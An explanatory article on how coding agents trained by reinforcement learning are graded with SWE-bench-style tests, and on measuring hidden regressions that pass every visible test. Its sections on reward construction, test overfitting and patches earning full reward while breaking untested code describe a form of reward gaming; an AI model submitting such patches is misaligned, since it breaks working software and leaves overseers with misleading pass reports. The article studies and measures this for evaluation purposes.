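# Measuring whether coding agents trained by reinforcement learning break working code while passing tests

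## How coding agents are trained and graded with tests

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model works on software with little or no human help. The model reads and edits files and runs commands until it submits a result. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) notes that frontier models train on tasks from real software projects, and that a task counts as solved when its test suite passes.

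Tests check only part of what a program does, so an agent can fix the intended bug, pass every test, and still break something that used to work. A regression is behaviour that was correct before a change and is wrong after it. It is a hidden regression if the tests that shaped the agent's patch fail to catch it. Hidden regressions are hard to measure because regressions are usually detected by running the test suite, which missed these.

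### Code, changes and tests

A repository contains a software project's files and the history of every recorded change. Each recorded change, called a commit, has a unique identifier, so anyone can restore the project as it stood at that point. A diff is the line-by-line difference between two versions of the code, and a patch is a diff in a form that a tool can apply to the files. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of commits to a project, which the maintainers discuss and then merge or reject. Many pull requests are meant to resolve an issue, which is a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature.

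A test suite is a project's collection of automated tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected one. Continuous integration means running these tests automatically on every proposed change, so maintainers learn of a failure before they merge the change.

### How an agent works on a task

The agent starts with the text of an issue and a copy of the repository inside a container, an isolated environment where the project's software already runs. The model writes a command, the container runs it, and the model receives the output before writing the next command. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a minimal version of this loop in which the agent has only a command line and no internet connection. The agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) has a command line, a search function, a file editor and a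 command for finishing the task. The agent's patch is the difference between the files at the start and the files at the end.

The agent can run tests of its own choosing while it works. Together AI observed that, after training, its agent tended to write a script that reproduced the bug, try some edge cases, and then look for existing tests in the repository to check that nothing else had broken. Together AI based this on selected examples rather than a count, but the examples show that an agent can look for regressions without being told to.

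It matters a great deal which tests had a hand in producing the patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, separate the checks that are visible during the search for a patch from the evidence that evaluators reserve for the final assessment. Visible tests, in the sense that matters here, are tests whose content or results can influence the agent's patch, in training or during the task. Held-out tests are tests whose content and results stay out of reach until the patch is final. Note that the tests behind a training reward are visible tests even if the agent never reads a line of them, since their results shape the model that writes the next patch. (Papers on training often call them "hidden tests", because the agent cannot open the files. They are not held-out tests.)

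### One training step

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing test reward the standard recipe for training software agents. One training step goes roughly as follows.

The training system picks a batch of issues and lets the current model attempt each one several times, independently. Together AI used 64 issues with 8 attempts each, which meant 512 containers running at once. When an attempt ends, the system runs the tests that belong to the task on the agent's final version of the code. Write $o_t(s)=1$ if test $t$ passes on the final code $s$, and $o_t(s)=0$ if it fails. With $m$ tests, the reward is the product

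$$R(s) = o_1(s) \times o_2(s) \times \dots \times o_m(s),$$

so one failing test brings the whole reward down to 0. A patch that fixes the issue and breaks one tested function earns exactly what an empty patch earns.

The system then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same issue. If there are $G$ attempts and attempt $c$ has reward $y_c$, its advantage is

$$A_c = y_c - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{d \neq c} y_d ,$$

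its own reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose 2 attempts out of 8 pass. Each passing attempt has an advantage of $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$, and each failing one has $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.29$. The baseline in *FC-SWE* (2026) also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the other rewards, whenever that is above zero; Together AI leaves the division out.

Finally, the system adjusts the model's parameters so that the text the model produced in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and the text it produced in attempts with a negative advantage becomes less probable. If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 pass, every advantage is zero and the issue contributes nothing to that update.

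In the basic version, every word and command in an attempt gets the same credit, so a needless edit in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Together AI ran into a version of this problem. An agent may have the right answer within ten steps and then patch random files, and a positive reward reinforces both. Together AI therefore dropped from the update any attempt that ran out of time, steps or context space. This helps with agents that keep working and never submit, but not with an agent that makes a stray edit, submits and passes.

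### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

The tests usually come from past pull requests, following the benchmark *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks.

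SWE-bench turns a pull request into a task by restoring the repository to its base commit, the state just before the change, and splitting the pull request's diff in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch, and all other changes become the gold patch, which serves as the reference fix. The model receives only the issue and the old code. Only the graders see the two patches, as Epoch AI explains for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset.

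Next, Jimenez and colleagues run the tests twice with the test patch in place, once on the old code and once after adding the gold patch. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks that an agent made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that existing behaviour still works. They discard any task without a fail-to-pass test. They also discard tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduced, because no one could guess its name from the issue. The median task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

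Grading repeats the procedure with the agent's patch in place of the gold patch. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. So SWE-bench grades for regressions, and most of its tests check for them.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the test patch edits. Its *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes this step loosely as "Run the repository's test suite", which sounds like the whole suite. The appendix to the original paper is more exact: the test command lists the files that the test patch edits, and the test framework runs every test in them. Pass-to-pass tests therefore come only from files where the original developer added or changed a test. If an agent's patch breaks a function whose tests are in another file, SWE-bench does not run those tests and the score stays the same. The project's own continuous integration might well have caught the failure.

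The current grading code, which the maintainers publish in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, adds some details that matter for counting regressions:

- Each task now carries its own evaluation script. Anyone who wants to know which files ran on a given task, particularly in a dataset that merely borrows the SWE-bench format, has to read that script.
- A pass-to-pass test that the framework skips does not count as a regression, whereas a skipped fail-to-pass test does count as a failure. In the 2023 paper any status other than a pass was a failure. Under the current rule, a patch that causes an existing test to skip loses nothing.
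- Tests that fail both before and after the gold patch have no effect on whether a task is resolved, and neither do tests that the gold patch itself breaks.

It was reasonable for SWE-bench to run only a few test files, since this takes far less compute than running all of them and the benchmark was meant to find out whether models could resolve issues at all. In 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of them. Later benchmarks based on SWE-bench have other problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken.

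### What published rewards include

Training sets for agents mostly copy this construction. In the setups that developers have described in detail, the rewards usually depend on the pass-to-pass tests as well as the fail-to-pass tests. Without the pass-to-pass tests, training would not penalize agents for breaking old behaviour.

Together AI trained DeepSWE on about 4,500 tasks and gave a reward of 1 only if the patch passed a selected sample of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within 5 minutes, so a regression that only an unselected test would catch does not lower the reward. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only when all tests of both kinds pass, although a later adjustment also takes into account why the attempt ended. *SWE-World* (2026) also counts both kinds, but it uses a second model to predict the test results instead of running the tests, so a regression lowers the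 reward only if that model predicts the failure.

Xu and colleagues also include both kinds of test, and their work explains why developers hesitate to give partial credit. The median SWE-bench task has 52 tests. If the reward were the fraction passed, an agent that changes nothing would score 51/52, or 98%, while an agent that fixes the issue but breaks two old tests would score 50/52, or 96%. In their experiments, training on the raw fraction soon collapsed. Their method, CodeLift, groups tests that give the same results across a set of attempts and gives more weight to the groups that fewer patches pass. A pass-to-pass test has no weight while every attempt passes it, but regains weight once an attempt breaks it. With this reward, their model solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, compared with 34.6% with the all-or-nothing reward.

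Some setups don't run tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based reward, such as the similarity between the model's patch and the developers' own. Without tests there is no pass-to-pass check, so a regression lowers a patch's reward only to the extent that it makes the patch less similar to the developers' patch.

Test-based rewards penalise regressions, often severely, but only those that the selected tests catch, and there is reason to think the tests miss a good deal. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 17,861 training tasks that had already passed the usual validation. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches and scored them with the same scorer that computes the training reward. On 5,351 tasks, nearly a third, such a patch still earned full reward. The audit was mainly concerned with patches that fail to fix the issue, so the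 figure does not estimate how often agents break other things.

### A patch that earns full reward

Here is an invented example. A shop's software has three short functions:

```python
def clean(text):
    return text.strip()

def parse_price(text):
    return float(clean(text))

def parse_tags(text):
    return clean(text).split(",")
```

An issue reports that `parse_price("1,200")` crashes, because Python cannot convert a string with a comma into a number. The agent traces the crash to `clean` and submits this patch:

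```diff
 def clean(text):
-    return text.strip()
+    return text.strip().replace(",", "")
```

The fail-to-pass test checks that `parse_price("1,200")` returns `1200.0`, and the pass-to-pass test checks that `parse_price(" 35 ")` still returns `35.0`. Both pass, so the reward is 1. But the patch also broke `parse_tags`, which depends on the same helper and has no test. `parse_tags("red,blue")` used to return two tags, `red` and `blue`, and now returns a single tag, `redblue`.

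A more careful agent would have removed the comma inside `parse_price` and left `clean` alone. That patch also gets a reward of 1. If both patches are among the 8 attempts at this issue, they get the same advantage, and the update makes both more likely. An evaluator who looks only at the reward cannot tell them apart either. How many patches that pass every visible test break behaviour that used to work, and how can an evaluator detect the break when no existing test covers it?

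## What counts as a regression

The simplest way to identify a regression is to look for a test that passed before the patch and fails after it. This wrongly counts failures where the test itself is at fault, the patch was meant to change the behaviour, or something outside the code changed.

### The definition

Run the version of a program from before a change and the version from after it on the same input, in the same environment. The change caused a regression if, for at least one permitted input, the old version met a requirement that still stands and the new version does not. Write $P$ for the old version, $P'$ for the new one, $D$ for the set of permitted inputs, and $R$ for the requirements that apply both before and after the change. There is a regression if

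$$\exists\, x \in D:\quad P(x) \text{ satisfies } R \ \text{ and } \ P'(x) \text{ does not.}$$

An input here is anything the program receives, including files, settings and the order of calls. A change counts as a regression if it breaks the program's behavior on even one input, such as `"red,blue"` for `parse_tags` in the invented shop from the previous section.

Requirements can cover speed as well as results. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* counts a significant slowdown as a regression. A 5% loss on a narrow benchmark is unlikely to qualify unless a broad benchmark also drops by more than 1%.

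Each version of the code has to be judged against the requirements that applied at the time. It helps to imagine a perfect test for each bug, which an evaluator could run on any past version and which adapts to what that version was meant to do and the libraries it was meant to work with. A version contains the bug exactly when it fails that test. Nobody can write such a test for a real project, but asking whether a version would pass it settles many of the cases below.

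Benchmarks have to rely on ordinary tests to detect regressions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same repository and recorded a regression whenever a test passed before a submission and failed after it. This rule can be applied automatically, but it misses regressions that no test covers, which the next section discusses, and it counts some failures caused by the test rather than the code.

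### Changes that are easy to confuse with regressions

| Case | Old version | New version | Regression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Incomplete fix | Wrong | Still wrong for some inputs | No |
| Bug in new functionality | Feature did not exist | Wrong | No |
| Intended change | Right under the old requirement | Right under the new requirement | No |
| Breaking interface change | Callers work | Callers need rewriting | Only if the old interface was still required |
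| Old bug exposed by a correct change | Already failed on this input, perhaps in another way | Fails visibly | No |

*Software Change Contracts* (Qi, Yi and Roychoudhury) lists regression bugs, incorrect bug fixes and incorrect feature updates as separate kinds of faulty change. Cuadron and Gupta examined 4,787 requests that their agents had failed. In 3,384 of them the agent only missed what the request asked for, in 1,153 it only broke something older, and in 250 it did both. Counting every failure as a regression would have overstated regressions more than threefold. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) avoids this by classifying each failed attempt separately by whether any existing test broke and by how many of the agent's own new tests pass.

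Intended changes are harder to separate by machine, since most patches are meant to change how the program behaves. A tool can find an input on which the old and new versions behave differently, but that does not show which version is right. Pradel (2025) built a tool called Testora that generates tests that behave differently on the two versions, then compares each difference with the intention expressed in the pull request's title, description and commit messages. Qi and colleagues propose that developers state the intended effect in a formal language for Java programs, so that a checker can compare it with what the program does. This is more exact, but someone has to write the formal statement. Testora has little information to use when the pull request is vague.

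A breaking interface change is one that forces other code to adapt, for example because a function has a new name or an extra required parameter. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched Python pull requests for 17 patterns of such changes. It found at least one in 3.45% of the file changes made by agents and 7.40% of those made by people. The rates per pull request are higher, at 11.3% and 21.18%, because a pull request usually touches several files and one match is enough to count it. Agents had a higher rate than people when restructuring existing code (6.72% of file changes against 4.36%) and when doing routine chores (9.35% against 4.95%). These are not regression rates, because the detector looks only at the form of the code. It flags a renamed function even if no other code calls it or the project meant to drop the old interface.

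A correct change can also expose an old bug. Suppose the shop's discount function has always miscalculated for prices above 1,000, but customers never noticed because the program crashed on `"1,200"` before reaching that function. A correct fix to `parse_price` lets the price through, and the customer sees a wrong discount. This is not a regression, since the old version failed on that input too. The Linux kernel's regression tracker has a standard note for closing such reports, "wasn't a regression, problem has always existed".

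Regressions are harder to classify when a patch exposes an old bug that previously did no harm. Suppose a function is meant to find the cheapest item in any list but always returns the first one. The shop sorts its list from lowest to highest price beforehand, so the page shows the correct item. An agent then removes the sort, which is reasonable because the function is supposed to work without it, and the page shows the wrong item. This is a regression for the customer and under the definition, because the page as a whole went from right to wrong, even though the faulty line is older than the agent's patch. An evaluation should count this case when measuring damage, but to assign blame it needs to record separately where the fault lies.

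### Hard cases

Definitions of a regression differ on whether they cover behaviour that the documentation never promised. Suppose `parse_tags` has always returned tags in the order the customer typed them, although this was never documented, and an agent speeds it up in a way that scrambles the order. If only documented behaviour counts as a requirement, the agent broke nothing. The Linux developers, by contrast, say a regression occurs if any practical use that worked with one kernel works worse or not at all with a newer one built with a similar configuration. They almost always count it as a regression even if the user could avoid the problem by updating other software or only one person seems to be affected.

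The Linux rule protects programs that run on top of the kernel but not outside modules that hook into its internals, and in very rare cases a security fix takes priority. Developers may also change an interface freely as long as no existing use breaks. The full rule seems too strict for grading agents, because an agent cannot see who uses the software elsewhere. A fairer version would count breaking undocumented behaviour as a regression when something in the repository depends on that behaviour, such as another function, an example or a valid test, since the agent could have found the dependency.

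A patch that makes an old test fail has not caused a regression if the test demands a result that was never correct, or one that the project has since dropped on purpose. By the end of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the projects' own developers had superseded 24.5% of the earlier tests of requested behaviour, and 255 of the 280 chains contained at least one such test. Their grader records the results of these tests but does not require a pass, because that would penalize agents for following later instructions.

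A model re-ran suspicious failures on the agent's code and confirmed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests as cases where a test was stricter than the written specification or contradicted it. The exact number is uncertain because models did the labelling, but roughly one failure in six is enough that an evaluator should read at least a sample of failing tests before reporting a regression rate.

Two changes can also cause a regression together when neither would alone. Suppose `price()` returns euros and the invoice page has its own copy of that code. One developer makes `price()` return cents and updates everything that calls it. Another removes the duplicate code, so that the invoice page calls `price()`. With both changes in place, the invoice page still expects euros and shows a 12-euro item as 1,200 euros. *Regression Tests to Expose Change Interaction Errors* (Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury)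 argues that testers should not treat changes as isolated, because subtle errors come from dependencies across several changes and can survive even in well-tested software.

The definition covers this case if $P$ is the version without either change and $P'$ is the version with both. But an evaluator who compares each commit only with the one before it will attribute the regression to whichever change the project merged last. Running all four combinations (neither change, each one alone, and both) shows that the interaction between the changes caused the regression.

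### Bugs that no commit introduced

Code can also stop working without anyone editing it. ElasticSearch, a search engine, could download plugins from GitHub. About seven months after developers wrote that code, GitHub changed its interface and the downloads failed. Even a perfect test would have passed when developers wrote the code, so no commit in ElasticSearch introduced the bug. Software engineers call this an extrinsic bug, as opposed to an intrinsic bug, which a commit introduces.

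The cause can also be a change in the project's requirements rather than an outside library. A project may decide that its software must run on a new operating system, or that a function now needs information its callers never had to supply. The existing code, which met the old requirements, is then wrong.

Extrinsic bugs are common enough to affect a count. They made up 21% of the bugs sampled from Nova, a part of the OpenStack cloud platform, and 9% of those from ElasticSearch. Nova has to run on many different systems, which may explain the gap. Researchers checked just under 60 bugs from each project by hand, using bug reports, discussions and code to judge whether a perfect test would have failed, so the percentages depend on their judgment. Whatever the exact share, a method that always names a commit as the cause will wrongly blame one for every extrinsic bug.

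The definition above requires the same environment for both versions, so an extrinsic bug is not a regression caused by the patch. If the patch itself upgrades a library and the upgrade breaks something, that is a regression, because the agent chose the upgrade. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by fixing the version of every library, as Cuadron and Gupta do by sealing each chain in an offline container. Otherwise, someone who re-tests a year-old patch with today's libraries may blame the agent for changes that other people made.

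### How often human fixes went wrong

People also break things when they fix bugs, so a rate for agents is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and had affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks, were incorrect 39% of the time. Developers who had never touched the relevant files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

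These figures are a baseline for large operating systems of that period, but they are not regression rates, because an incorrect fix may have either broken something else or failed to cure the original bug. They also describe fixes that developers had already released, whereas benchmarks usually test an agent's patch before anyone has reviewed it. In Yan and Kjolstad's benchmark, where agents extend a library for calculations on large arrays, patches by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests 16% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier Opus 4.6. The similarity to Yin and colleagues' range is coincidental and does not show that agents and people are equally careful.

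### Rates and their denominators

A regression rate divides an amount of damage by a number of opportunities to cause it, and there are several reasonable ways to count both. Suppose that $N$ patches are under test, and that patch $i$ breaks $b_i$ of the $n_i$ pass-to-pass tests for its task. Then

$$\text{test-level rate} = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{patch-level rate} = \frac{\text{number of patches with } b_i > 0}{N}.$$

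The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026). TDAD is a tool that shows a coding agent which existing tests its change might affect. It analyses a Python repository, uses names, function calls and imports to link each test to the code it appears to exercise, and writes the links to a text file. After editing the code, the agent searches this file for the tests linked to its change, runs them and repairs what fails.

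Alonso and colleagues tried it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware.

| | Without TDAD | With TDAD |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty patches | 86 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass failures | 562 | 155 |
| Test-level rate | 6.08% | 1.82% |
| Patches with at least one failure | 26 | 25 |
| Patch-level rate | 30.2% | 33.8% |

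(Alonso and colleagues print 33.3% for the last figure, but 25 out of 74 is 33.8%.)

The test-level rate fell by 70%, while the patch-level rate rose slightly. Part of the rise comes from a smaller denominator, because both rates exclude empty patches and the agent submitted 26 of them with TDAD instead of 14. The number of patches that broke something hardly changed.

Most of the fall in the test-level rate comes from very few patches. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the agent without TDAD submitted a patch that broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests, which is 57% of the 562 failures. If this patch had broken only one test, the test-level rate would have been 2.6% rather than 6.08%. The patch-level rate would still have been 30.2%, because the patch counts once either way.

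With TDAD, the agent's patch for the same task broke 12 tests. Leaving the task out of both columns gives test-level rates of 2.7% without TDAD and 1.7% with it, so the reduction shrinks from 70% to about 35%. The patch-level rates barely change, to 29.4% and 32.9%. On another Astropy task, the patch without TDAD broke all 80 tests, and with TDAD the agent submitted nothing. Leaving out both tasks makes the test-level rates practically the same, at 1.81% and 1.74%.

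TDAD may still have an effect. Removing one side's worst results after seeing them biases the comparison against the other side, and preventing disasters is a real benefit. But the evidence for a large effect rests on two tasks out of 100, and Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests. Their follow-up with another model adds little evidence, since they found no regressions on 25 tasks with or without TDAD. The agent without TDAD produced only 10 patches there, and finding no regressions in 10 patches is compatible with a true patch-level regression rate of about 25%.

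A third setup shows the same pattern. When Alonso and colleagues told the agent to write tests first without showing it which existing tests were at risk, the test-level rate rose to 9.94%, but the patch-level rate was 33.3%, about the same as with TDAD. Four patches that broke all their tests account for 683 of the 799 failures.

Alonso and colleagues prefer the test-level rate because it reflects severity. They argue that breaking 322 tests is worse than breaking one. This is often true, but the number of failing tests also depends on how many tests run the broken code. A typo that stops a central file from loading will fail every test that needs the file, and a developer will notice it the first time they run the suite. A rounding error on invoices might fail one test and cost much more. The test-level rate gives the most weight to the damage that is easiest to notice, so the patch-level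 rate is a better main measure of hidden regressions, preferably reported with the number of tests that each patch broke.

Regression rates are higher when measured over longer units of work. In the first attempts that Cuadron and Gupta analysed, agents broke a previously passing test in about 2.5% of requests, but in 35% of the 20-request chains made up of those requests. Yan and Kjolstad instead measured the share of failed attempts that included a regression, which ranged from 44.1% to 65.4% across agents. That share rises if an agent gets better at everything except avoiding regressions, so it is a poor way to compare how much damage agents do.

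These rates count only regressions that a test caught. In Alonso and colleagues' main experiment, no patch both fixed its issue and broke a pass-to-pass test. An all-or-nothing reward would therefore have given nothing to the patches they counted as harmful, and the patches it would have rewarded all look harmless.

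## What a passing test suite shows

When an evaluator reports that a patch passed its tests, readers may take this to mean any of three things. The narrowest is that the patch passes the tests selected for the task. A broader claim is that it passes every test in the project. The broadest is that it meets the requirement, meaning it fixes the issue and leaves everything else working. The shop patch that strips commas in `clean` breaks the tags, but it passes both selected tests and would pass the whole suite because `parse_tags` has no test.

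Even the claim that a patch passed the listed tests can be false if the grader parses the test log incorrectly. SWE-bench identifies passing tests by searching the log's text. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this search often failed when a test's entry spanned two lines. In one Django task, the list of pass-to-pass tests contained "Regression for #9362", which is part of a test's description, not its name. Correcting the search changed the test lists for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passing.

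### Oracles and coverage

A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is right, which is called the test oracle. The oracle is usually an assertion, such as `assert parse_price(" 35 ") == 35.0`, but there are other kinds, and each fails in different ways.

| Oracle | Compares the result with | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | A value someone wrote down | The value is wrong or needlessly specific |
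| Old version of the program | What the code did before the patch | Treats intended changes as errors and protects old bugs |
| Reference patch | What the code does with the developers' fix | Treats the developers' incidental choices as requirements |
| Person | Their understanding of the requirement | Reviewers disagree and overlook distant effects |

The old version of the code is a natural oracle for regressions but a poor one for the fix itself. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that added generated tests to an automatic repair tool, which then introduced fewer regressions in 16 of the 19 relevant cases. Incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two. They warn that assertions copied from a buggy program can preserve the behaviour that needs to change.

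Coverage is the share of the code that a test suite runs. It shows which code the tests reached, but a test can run a line without checking what the line produced:

```python
def test_tags():
    parse_tags("red,blue")
```

This test runs every line of `parse_tags` and `clean`, so their line coverage is 100%. But it fails only if the program crashes, so it still passes with the patch that merges the two tags into one.

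Real test suites have the same gap. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took the developers' patches from SWE-bench Verified, undid one block of code at a time and reran the task's tests. The tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. When the researchers also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, the share that looked unnecessary fell to 3%. So most of those blocks affected the program's behavior in ways the tests did not check.

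### Running the rest of the project's tests

The easiest way to find missed regressions is to run the existing test files that SWE-bench skips. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this for 877 accepted SWE-bench Verified patches from three agents, looking for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's.

Such failures occurred in 68 patches, or 7.8%. One Django task required session data to use an older encoding under a certain setting. The agent's patch encoded the data in a form that the existing decoder could not read, and a test in another file caught the error.

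This method raises false alarms when a test is flaky, meaning it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the patch. Wang and colleagues therefore reran the tests in question 20 times with the reference patch. They also ignored patches that failed only formatting checks, such as a ban on trailing spaces. They call the remaining failures regressions, but they compared each patch with the reference patch, not with the old code. An evaluator who wants to count regressions should also confirm that each test passed before the change.

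### Comparing behaviour with the reference patch

To find regressions that no existing test covers, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works as follows:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the code that either patch changed. It picks up to ten of these functions, preferring those closest to the change.
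2. For each function, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads both patches and the surrounding code, and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. The tool runs each promising test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The full developer suite had missed 215 of these.

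One of them concerns SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but the library now accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it used to reject. PatchDiff exposed the regression by trying to create such a point.

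Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches to find out which differences were errors. They judged 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the detail on which the patches differed. In two of the four correct cases, the test used an input the program was never meant to handle, and in the other two, the difference came from an unrelated change in the reference patch. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else. Another 3 made unnecessary changes that did harm, for example by putting duplicate entries in a list. The other 8 fixed the issue only partly or contained plain coding errors.

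These counts allow a rough estimate of how often accepted patches cause regressions. If the sample is typical, about 37 of the 260 patches caused one, based on 11 of the 77 sampled. Another 23 patches failed the full developer suite although PatchDiff found no difference, which brings the total to about 60 of 877, or 7%. This is probably low because it treats all the undecided patches as harmless, though with a sample of 77 the estimate could be off in either direction. Wang and colleagues estimate 11% for incorrect patches of every kind, which would rise to about 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong.

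Training rewards mostly rely on the same type of test. If a trained agent behaved like these three, around 7% of the patches that earned full reward would contain a hidden regression. The three agents date from early 2025 or earlier and resolved 53% to 62% of the tasks, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

The sample also suggests looking for errors in what the agent added. In 21 of the 77 patches, the agent's version differed from the developers' because it added something, and in only 4 because it left something out. Such additions account for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches.

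Wu and colleagues report a similar check on Java repairs, which gives a better idea of the false alarm rate. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On closer inspection, 10 of the flagged patches were wrong and the other 6 were false alarms.

### Adding generated tests to the benchmark

UTBoost, Yu and colleagues' tool, also uses the reference patch as its oracle, but it is meant to improve the benchmark's own tests. GPT-4o reads the issue and the existing tests, then finds where a new test belongs by choosing a file, then a function, then specific lines. It writes dozens of candidate tests per task. If the reference patch and an accepted patch give different results on one of them, two of the researchers check whether the original tests were inadequate.

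Researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. In one, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, `x` and `y`. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had missing data. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only `x` had missing data.

On the affected tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified (15.7%) and 170 of 599 in SWE-bench Lite (28.4%). These rates cover only tasks known to have weak tests, so they are a poor estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark. With the new tests and the corrected log reading, the top agent on the Verified leaderboard fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent in second place.

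The tests were cheap to generate, at about $1.60 per task, but the method needs at least one accepted patch to compare with the reference. Because the model writes tests about the issue, the method is also better suited to finding incomplete fixes, as in the seaborn case, than to finding damage elsewhere in the repository.

Generated tests can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues report that SWE-ABS, another project that strengthens SWE-bench Verified, produced new tests tied to quirks of the reference patch for 53 of the 500 tasks. Its developers removed or revised those tests by hand. The final suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, about 20%. The accuracy of that figure depends on the quality of the added tests.

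A generated test that fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch can still accept incorrect patches or reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, that also runs generated tests on pools of other patches, some acceptable and some not. The best setup produced tests with the right fail-to-pass result on 59% of tasks, but its tests also accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled incorrect on only 9% of tasks. That standard is demanding, and the labels come from the original benchmarks' own tests, which have gaps.

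### Planting faults

Another approach is mutation testing, in which a tool plants a small fault in the code, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, and runs the suite to see whether any test fails. Repeating this with many different faults gives the share that the suite catches.

Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in patched code from 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Recent agents wrote the patches, and many of these agents had also added their own tests.

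| Tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's tests for the task | 77.1% |
| Tests the agent added | 68.1% |
| Existing regression tests in the same files | 45.6% |

The agents' tests also caught 102 (22.7%) of the faults that the benchmark's tests missed, so they are worth running even where a benchmark supplies its own. They caught 73.2% of the faults in code that the task needed, but only 31.2% of those in code that it did not need. Unneeded code made up about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch, and when Goel and colleagues probed these blocks, 89% of them changed what the program did.

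The share of regressions that the benchmark would catch may differ from the 77.1% figure for planted faults. All the planted faults were in code that the patch had changed, but a regression may only show up in another function that depends on that code. Some planted faults don't change the program's behaviour, so missing them is not a flaw in the suite. Real mistakes may also be harder to detect than a flipped comparison.

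### When the agent's tests share its misunderstanding

Mutation testing, which plants faults in code to see whether tests catch them, also can't show whether an agent's own tests expect the right behaviour. Suppose an agent misreads the issue, implements the wrong behaviour and then writes a test that expects it. A planted fault changes that behaviour, so the test fails and appears effective. Mutation testing measures how well a test detects changes in what the code does now, which may not be what it should do.

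Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied this problem directly in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. On 449 tasks, they had the same language model write a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue. They then ran the benchmark's withheld tests on every patch that passed the generated test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of 229 such patches failed (21.8%), and with GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%). Both models are old, and the rates may well be lower for current ones. The study did not separate bad tests from bad patches, or incomplete fixes from regressions.

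Coverage would have been little help in identifying the patches that failed. The generated tests ran an average of about 90% of the changed lines in those patches, compared with 95% in the patches that passed.

Letting the model revise its work until the generated test passed slightly increased the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests. Another 22 of Claude's patches passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests, which raised its overall rate to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 35.9%.

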